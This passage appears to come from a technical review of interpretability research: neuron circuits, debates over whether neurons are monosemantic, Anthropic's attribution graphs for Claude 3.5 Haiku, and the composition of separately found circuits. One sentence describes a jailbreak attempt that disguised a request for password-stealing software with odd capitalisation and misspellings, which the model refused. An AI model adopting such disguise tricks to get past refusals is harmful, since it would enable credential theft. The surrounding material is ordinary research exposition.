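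The team tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to rank the parts by their estimated effect. They kept the highest-ranked parts, replaced all the others with their averages, and measured the gap between the two verbs' scores on 40 new pairs:

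*faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap in full model − gap with nothing)*

Here "nothing" means the averages replace every part under study. A perfect circuit scores 1. The team then replaced the circuit with the averages and kept everything else, which should give a ratio of 0. They called this test completeness, though it is less thorough than Wang's test of the same name because it removes the circuit only as a whole.

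Neuron activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the output vector did, but still somewhat larger than those built from autoencoder features. The remaining gap came from the method of ranking. Integrated gradients, the usual choice, estimates a part's effect by averaging over several steps between the two sentences, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. Arora's team instead held the non-linear operations fixed at their values for the sentence in question, which makes the network linear in its parts. A neuron's score is then

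*(activation in the original − activation in the altered sentence) × slope*

where the slope says how much the verb gap changes per unit of activation in the simplified network. This takes one backward pass through the network where the team's version of integrated gradients took ten. They simplified the network only for the ranking, and ran the final tests on the original model. About 200 neurons now came close to a perfect score on both tests, as small a circuit as the autoencoder features gave. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models pointed the same way.

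This removes one argument for autoencoders, at least on tasks of this type. It does not show that the 200 neurons have clear meanings, because a circuit can be small and faithful even if nobody knows what its parts detect.

To address that question, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had used transcoders in 2025 to trace how another model handled the same question. An automatic search found 257 neurons with a substantial effect. The team picked 23 whose machine-written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Adjusting five of the six groups changed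 the model's first choice, but adjusting the group for the general idea of a state did not.

Changing a single neuron's activation made the model give the state instead of its capital on most of a set of 50 such questions, which is strong evidence that this neuron has a consistent role. The six groups match those of Lindsey and colleagues, but this is less surprising given that the team selected the 23 neurons for their descriptions. The other 234 neurons also affect the answer, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

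### One shape behind cats and cars

The argument reached a wider public on 15 October 2026, when Cammarata withdrew an interpretation he had helped establish. He did so in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and is now at Goodfire, which develops and sells interpretability tools.

Cammarata returned to the images that excite the cat-and-car neuron and asked what single feature they might share. His answer was that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron", as quoted in *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also excite the neuron, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds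 pool tables and notes that a dobermann's face does not excite it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

On this reading the puzzling weight makes sense, because a V-shaped front is reasonable evidence for a sports car. The description also covers flames and pool tables, which would be unexpected for a neuron that detects cats and cars. Still, almost any two pictures have something in common, so a description based on looking at pictures needs to be tested on new ones. Testing the neuron on drawn Vs with different angles and widths, like the drawings used to test the curve detectors, would show how much of the response the shape explains and whether cat legs fit the pattern.

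Cammarata's general explanation is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its inputs look unrelated to anyone who examines it only at the end of training.

The two explanations predict different things when a network is short of space. Under superposition, unrelated features should share neurons. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. He attributes the illegible last layer of the original to faults in its design. In a network with the same size and training data but a better architecture, he found 99–100% of that layer's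 neurons easy to interpret. A 2022 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread had already reported more understandable neurons after another design change, a different activation function. Both results depend on people's judgements of what is understandable.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In*, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. For superposition to be useful, later neurons must read out the combination, as in the example with the apple and the dice. He says that no later neurons in InceptionV1 read out this one, and to his knowledge no one has published a second circuit of the right kind. Gorton's curve features also spread across neurons, but Gorton didn't test whether later layers read them.

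Even if most neurons have a single function, superposition may still exist elsewhere. All of a model's neurons write to the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so their outputs have to share directions.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each neuron in such models multiplies two weighted sums, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole, and a neuron's two poles may have different roles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, often with smaller related ones, about 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

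The new estimate counts main jobs, while the 1.7% figure from 2023 that many readers compared it with is the share of neurons whose activations could be predicted fairly well from a short explanation. The 2023 figure comes from a similar project that Cammarata worked on at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and the team scored how well someone could predict the neuron's activations from it. The explanation accounted for more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. A neuron with one main job can still fail this test, because the explanation may be vague or may predict the wrong strength for each word. Cammarata says the new estimate varies with how far one looks into weak activations and what one regards as a single thing.

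Counting poles rather than neurons also affects the percentage. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and those two jobs could be different.

A second look at GPT-2 XL gives a better comparison because the model is the same. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons to have one main meaning. Most of the jump must therefore come from better tools, a more generous criterion or both, rather than from newer models being tidier. The published numbers do not separate the two explanations, but applying the 2023 score to the new descriptions would help.

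*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that this confusion is common in the field. Researchers have called a unit monosemantic, or single-meaning, for any of several reasons: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a concept, it has a short description, it plays one causal role, or no one can split it further. A unit may pass one of these tests and fail another. The cat-and-car neuron may well have a short description, "V shapes", and still contribute to two different decisions in later layers.

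### Descriptions that predict a neuron

The company's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It stud
ies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each MLP layer into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The first test measured how many neurons matter at once. On each token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Weak activations, which often look like noise, therefore contribute fairly little in total, and a description that covers only strong activations may be enough for many purposes.

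Next, they traced which earlier parts made a neuron fire and which later parts used the result, and grouped the firings by these connections into "modes". Two texts about different subjects belong to the same mode if the network processes them the same way. This criterion suits a circuit diagram better than whether the texts look alike to a person. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed those of the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and his co-authors accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

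Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations word by word. When these predictions replaced the real values, they undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that a replacement could restore.
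- A model wrote new text that excited the neuron more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A description that merely summarises known examples will find the last of these tests the hardest to pass. The first is easier because random text seldom resembles what activates a particular neuron, so even a loose description could do well. The 73% is the most relevant to circuits because it measures whether the description can replace the neuron inside the model, much as Nanda's team replaced neurons with formulas in the addition network. But it applies only when the neuron fires strongly.

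Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are readable. The company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. But the conclusion does not reflect well on the company's earlier methods. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, its chief executive, Eric Ho, had promoted sparse autoencoders as a way to resolve superposition.

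### Objections and a test on 23 models

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worried that even if every description were correct, researchers might not be able to guarantee that they understood everything a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with a neuron for something innocent, such as socks, and researchers could not tell this from either description.

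His first objection is about where to draw a line, and better measurements could settle much of it. His second is about how neurons combine. Even 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs, and a large model has millions of neurons, so a dictionary of neurons leaves most of the work of explaining circuits undone.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 November, tests the sparsity result and has not been peer-reviewed. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense and six mixture-of-experts. It set the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

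Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number needed rose in all four dense families, though by widely varying amounts.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
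| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A fixed percentage is a somewhat stricter limit for large models, because their loss is lower to begin with and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. That may account for part of the rise.

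The post also questions the figure for Goodfire's own model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and his co-authors left the shared expert untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, which is still sparse.

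inneratom-ai also found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked highly selective when measured only on the tokens that the router sent to them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The check did not include Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

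These results measure how many neurons are active, not what the neurons mean, so they don't test Cammarata's 90% estimate. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if every one had a clear function. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the estimate.

The large counts are also compatible with the circuit of 200 neurons for verb agreement. Arora's team measured only the choice between two forms of one verb and cancelled out everything that singular and plural sentences have in common. To predict ordinary text, a model also needs the neurons that make a verb likely at that point, keep track of the topic and match the style. The number of neurons an explanation requires therefore depends mostly on how much of the model's behaviour it is meant to cover.

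## Multi-step reasoning and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on how features combine inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model it had released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Haiku.

They wanted to know whether a model reaches some answers through intermediate steps that it doesn't write down. Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a model could instead have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. If it takes both steps, that is composition within a circuit, because the part that finds the capital uses the output of the part that finds the state.

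### How the method works

The researchers first replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, which are easier to trace. A transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large set. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but it does not show how an MLP layer turns input features into output features. This step is hard to trace through the original layer because a feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so its effect on a later feature depends on whatever else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had explored transcoders for circuit analysis in a 2024 paper.

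Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If *xₖ* is the residual stream at layer *k*, the activations of the features there are

*aₖ = J(Eₖ xₖ)*

where *Eₖ* is a matrix of learned weights and *J* sets any value below a threshold to zero. The predicted output of the MLP layer at layer *m* is

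*ŷₘ = Σ Dₖₘ aₖ*

where the sum runs over layer *m* and all earlier layers, and *Dₖₘ* is another matrix of learned weights. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained transcoders for a small 18-layer test model, and the best had an error of about 11.5%. When its features replaced the test model's MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

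To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore corrected the errors by adding back the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fixed the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model gives the original model's output on that prompt, so the agreement is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

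With the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

*effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two*

A feature's total input is the sum of the effects arriving at it. An attribution graph records these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. Its connections show how strongly each node drives the others. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers removed the nodes and connections that contributed least to the output. This typically left about a tenth of the nodes and reduced the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The remaining graph could still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

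The researchers then sorted related features into groups by hand and drew a simplified diagram of how the groups affect one another. To test the diagram, they changed the activations of a whole group in the original model. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results. They usually set a group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values, which is a stronger intervention than setting them to zero (ablation).

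Lindsey and colleagues applied each intervention over a range of layers and held the activations in those layers at the altered values, so effects on features in those layers had to agree with the graph. Only effects on later features and on the model's answer could contradict it, so the researchers gave most weight to the answers.

### From Dallas to Austin

The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. In the graph, features for Dallas and, to a lesser extent, features for the word "state" activate a group of features connected with Texas. Features for "capital" separately activate a group that promotes naming a capital city. Both groups raise the score of "Austin", partly through further features that promote that word.

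No single feature in the Texas group represents the state in general. One, for instance, responds to text about Texas law and government. The researchers grouped these features because their link to Texas matters most on this prompt, but on another prompt the legal meaning might matter more. The "Texas" step in the diagram is therefore partly the researchers' summary of these features.

The graph also has a direct connection from the Dallas features to "Austin", so Haiku seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

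When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but the capital-naming features barely changed. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

The most informative test replaced the Texas features with those for another place. The researchers found the California features using a similar prompt about Oakland. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the results for California and four other places.

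| Features inserted | City in the prompt they came from | Strength of insertion | Model's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt mentioned Dallas every time, so an association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain these answers. Suppressing Texas might make the model guess another state capital, but not Constantinople. The later part of the circuit must take a place from the earlier part and find its capital. Like the swapped names in the indirect-object experiments, this test checks a prediction about which wrong answer the model will give.

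The insertions had to be stronger for places that are not US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. The experiment shows that the route through the state can determine the answer. Because of the strength of the insertions, it does not show how much of the usual 98% comes from that route and how much from the shortcut.

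### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic makes it easier to check what a feature does, because researchers can test it on every possible input. The team gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature at the equals sign. This let them describe each feature's behaviour on these sums fully instead of guessing from examples of text.

For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main kinds of calculation. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which then activates features for sums ending in 5. Both paths raise the score of 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Other features estimate the size with intermediate precision.

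The feature for "6 and 9" acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explained why the model needs such an intermediate step. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5, using only the separate digits as input. Let *p(a)* be what the first digit contributes to the feature's input and *q(b)* what the second contributes, and suppose that the feature fires when the total is above zero. To detect 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs

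*p(1) + q(4) > 0* and *p(2) + q(3) > 0*

Adding these and rearranging the terms gives

*[p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)] > 0*

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model can avoid this mistake by first detecting particular pairs of numbers and then grouping the pairs that have the same sum.

The interventions mostly agreed with this account. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the path for the last digit but left the estimate of size largely intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the right tens digit and ending in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for 9 produced 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92, and the team warned against reading too much into the 98. The experiments are better evidence for two separate paths than for any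 exact rule about what happens when one path fails.

When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for that answer contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. A model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training data, and it may learn to do arithmetic in another way.

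Whether this counts as an identifiable algorithm depends on how orderly one expects an algorithm to be. Individual steps are clear, and some have passed causal tests, but Ameisen and colleagues described the whole as "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". The account is looser than the one for the small transformer that does modular addition.

The two cases may still have something in common. At about the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark found directions in language models that represent a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these directions preserved much of the models' ability to add, which fits a version of the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues thought their features showed high- and low-precision versions of the same method, but some of those features, such as one for numbers that start with 95,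 do not fit a periodic description. The geometry matters for composition because a later layer can use an intermediate sum only if an earlier layer stored it in a form the later layer can read. Goodfire also published a study of the geometry of arithmetic in May 2026.

### How intermediate results are reused

The feature for "6 and 9" is also active in text that contains no written sum. In academic citations, for example, it helps predict the year a journal volume appeared. The journal *Polymer* started in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, which has the last digit expected from 9 + 9. This is good evidence that circuits share parts, since the same feature contributes to both arithmetic and citations.

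A shared part creates a problem when its result is only one step in a longer calculation. To complete "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model has to compute 9 without giving it as the answer. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying 9, but they also feed features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour continuing with the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that the model might use this strategy more generally, based on the graph for this one expression.

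Intermediate results can also affect several words of text. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word influenced the wording that led up to it.

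The researchers inserted features for "rabbit" and "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The model represented planned words with the same features that respond when it reads those words.

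Different circuits may therefore exchange results in a common format. In July 2026 researchers reported a shared "workspace" of representations that a model can put into words. The intermediate step through Texas and the planned word "rabbit" could plausibly belong to such a workspace. The estimate "near 92" seems less likely to belong, because Haiku described a different method when asked how it had added the numbers.

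### Attention and the limits of one prompt

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there they believed they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The examples can show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how common it is.

Tracing sometimes fails because of the error nodes. In one case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd capital letters and misspellings, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

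Another serious limitation is that the attention weights are fixed, so the graph shows what information an attention head moves but not why the head attended to that position. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which makes an induction head work. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that earlier methods had explained this case better.

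The gap can include the main part of a calculation. When Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added an account of attention patterns to the graphs. Researchers can write a head's query and key as sums of features, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier position. In the Aunt Sally example, the important pair should be a feature for the current word "Aunt" and one for a position just after "Aunt". The drawback is that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

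A graph also describes only one prompt, so to explain a behaviour in general, researchers would need to know which connections recur across prompts. The weights between transcoder features do not depend on the prompt, but many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. The inputs for arithmetic are easier to list than those for most behaviours, so Ameisen and colleagues could avoid this problem by considering only features that were active on sums. They found, for instance, that features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the combinations "6 and 9" and "7 and 8".

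Overly specific features make the problem worse. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Someone comparing the twelve graphs would therefore have to decide which features count as the same step.

The researchers had made these grouping decisions by hand. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. In 2026, Arora and colleagues, who had the same problem with neurons, developed ADAG, a pipeline that traces circuits and describes them automatically. They reported that it goes a long way towards solving the problem. Automatic grouping saves work and makes the procedure repeatable, but someone still has to test whether each group plays a single role in the model.

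### Whether the replacement takes the same steps

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without using the same steps as the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the activations in the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable about effects a few layers away than about long chains.

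Cross-layer transcoders can miss steps in multi-step reasoning because a single feature can write to many layers. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a transcoder trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a pattern in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another, so it misrepresents the original model if the model works that way.

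*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the problem in a small artificial model of logical functions whose true circuit was known. The transcoder could replace a calculation that took several successive steps with a sum of one-step calculations, and the usual penalty on active features could favour this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes suggested very different circuits for the same behaviour.

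In the Dallas example, this bias casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the step through Texas. A transcoder that tends to flatten chains might add a false direct connection from Dallas to Austin, but it would be less likely to add a false intermediate step. The swaps are independent evidence for that step, because the researchers carried them out on Haiku itself. The published interventions include no comparable test of the shortcut.

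Other groups have since applied the method to other models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Arora and colleagues found matching groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Because neurons are part of the model itself and leave no reconstruction error, this finding makes it unlikely that the transcoder created the step through Texas. But their ranking method also holds attention weights fixed, so it does not explain why the model attends to "Dallas".

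## Joining separately found circuits: string editing and syllables

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for "6 and 9" helps with both sums and citations, so two circuits can share a part. That leaves open how much whole circuits have in common, and whether researchers can join two separately found circuits to do something neither does alone. If every task had its own circuit with no shared parts, a full list of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model.

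### Names and coloured objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect-object circuit with the circuit for a task that looks quite different. The prompt gives one solved example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small did poorly at this, so the team used GPT-2 medium and first had to find the indirect-object circuit again in the larger model. They found the same kinds of heads that Wang's team had described.

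GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Path patching showed that duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated word "pencil". Other heads, called content gatherers, carry information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, and mover heads then attend to a colour and copy it. The circuit for names uses repetition to steer the mover heads away from a word, whereas this one uses it to direct their attention to a colour. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Doing the same to other heads in those layers had no effect on average.

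The researchers kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects on each task. This gave 32 heads across the two tasks, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both circuits. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover appeared only in the circuit for names, and three content gatherers appeared only in the circuit for colours.

Any two circuits can be expected to share some components, so the team also examined two other tasks. The circuit for completing a range of years had 18 components and shared three with the circuit for names and four with the one for colours. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components and shared four with both, all of them movers. The 78% overlap is therefore well above the usual level, at least for these four tasks.

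To test whether the shared heads also work together in the same way, the team looked at the inhibition heads, which were active on the colour task but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When the team forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

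The rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong ones. The effect on the mover heads is more informative, because the researchers had not altered them. These heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer's score. This is what we would expect from the indirect-object circuit, so the link between inhibition heads and movers seems to work the same way on both tasks, even though the model normally makes little use of it on the second.

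Tasks may stop sharing individual heads as models grow. For each task, Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output. Five heads were on both lists in GPT-2 large, but none were in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. Several heads in GPT-2 XL still played the same role on both tasks, so the tasks may share a procedure there without sharing the parts that carry it out.

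### Why overlap is hard to interpret

How much two circuits overlap depends on the size of the components they are built from. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found, in five models, that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers used much the same components for every task. Circuits made of neurons differed between tasks, but they also differed between examples of the same task. Two circuits that share many heads may therefore share only components that the model uses for many tasks.

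The overlap between two tasks' circuits also depends on which circuits researchers happen to find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time with the rest of the network set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. By comparison, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, reported overlaps of 15% to 21% between circuits for different grammar tasks. Because of the penalty, 4.1% isn't typical of repeated searches, but it shows that a low overlap doesn't prove that a model handles two tasks differently.

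A single circuit that performs two tasks does not prove that the tasks share a mechanism either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a search on a mixture of examples from two tasks, one of them arithmetic, that returned one circuit faithful on both. But the circuit found separately for each task could not perform the other task, and across the pairs tested, 88–99% of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or other of the separate circuits, so the search had in effect combined the two.

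Some pairs of tasks share little circuitry. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared language and arithmetic circuits in five models and found them largely separate. Even the circuits for analysing the structure of sentences and of arithmetic expressions transferred poorly. The main experiments covered only the first token of each answer.

### Ten string operations

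Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, chose tasks whose relationships are known in advance. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to carry out written instructions for editing strings of symbols. Six of the ten operations take one string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
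| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four take two strings and either join them in one of two orders or delete one of them. The trained model's accuracy was at least 94% on the one-string tasks and at least 83% on the two-string tasks.

To find the circuit for an operation, the team learned a mask, which is a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each activation. An activation with a one keeps its real value, and an activation with a zero takes its average over examples of that operation:

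*a′ᵢ = mᵢ aᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) āᵢ*

Here *aᵢ* is the real value, *āᵢ* the average and *mᵢ* the mask's entry. The network's weights stay fixed, and training changes only the mask, so as to minimise

*difference from the full model's output + λ Σ mᵢ*

The second term penalises large circuits. Gradient-based training can't adjust a number that is either 0 or 1, so the team let each entry take any value in between and gradually pushed it to 0 or 1. For one of the two-string operations, five runs with different random seeds all gave the same mask. The method was therefore consistent in this test, though it doesn't search for alternative circuits, which Chen's team did.

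Nearly all the circuits closely reproduced the full model's behavior on their own operation. The team then tested each circuit on the other operations. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could mostly copy a string, but the copy circuit could not perform their operations. Copying is a natural part of those operations, and most of the copy circuit, the smallest of the ten, was contained in the others.

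The score for such a test can be misleading. On the swap task, the copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement with the full model. But copying and swapping differ only at the two ends of the string, and at those positions the score was 0.01 because the circuit was still copying.

Overlap was again a poor guide to what a circuit can do. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift had some of the highest overlaps, with any two sharing between 36% and 42% of each circuit's activations. Yet they did worse on one another's tasks than many circuits that overlapped less.

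### Joining two masks

Mondorf and colleagues joined two circuits by taking the union of their masks, which keeps every activation that belongs to at least one of them. They then tested the union on the one-string operations. The results include gains, compromises and complete losses:

| Circuits joined | Tested on | First alone | Second alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat, reverse | echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
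| repeat, reverse | copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| swap, reverse | shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| swap, reverse | reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| swap, repeat | reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| swap, repeat | repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse, echo | echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

The reverse circuit alone scores 96% on reversing, but its union with the swap circuit scores only 45%, even though the union contains the whole reverse circuit. The swap circuit alone scores 27%, which is less surprising given that swapping the ends of a string of two or three symbols also reverses it.

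This happens because a circuit learned as a mask depends on the activations outside it. The reverse circuit was trained with all other activations fixed at their averages for reversing. In the union, activations that belong only to the swap circuit vary with the input, and activations that belong to neither circuit are fixed at their averages for the first circuit's task, which is swapping. The result therefore depends on the order of the two circuits.

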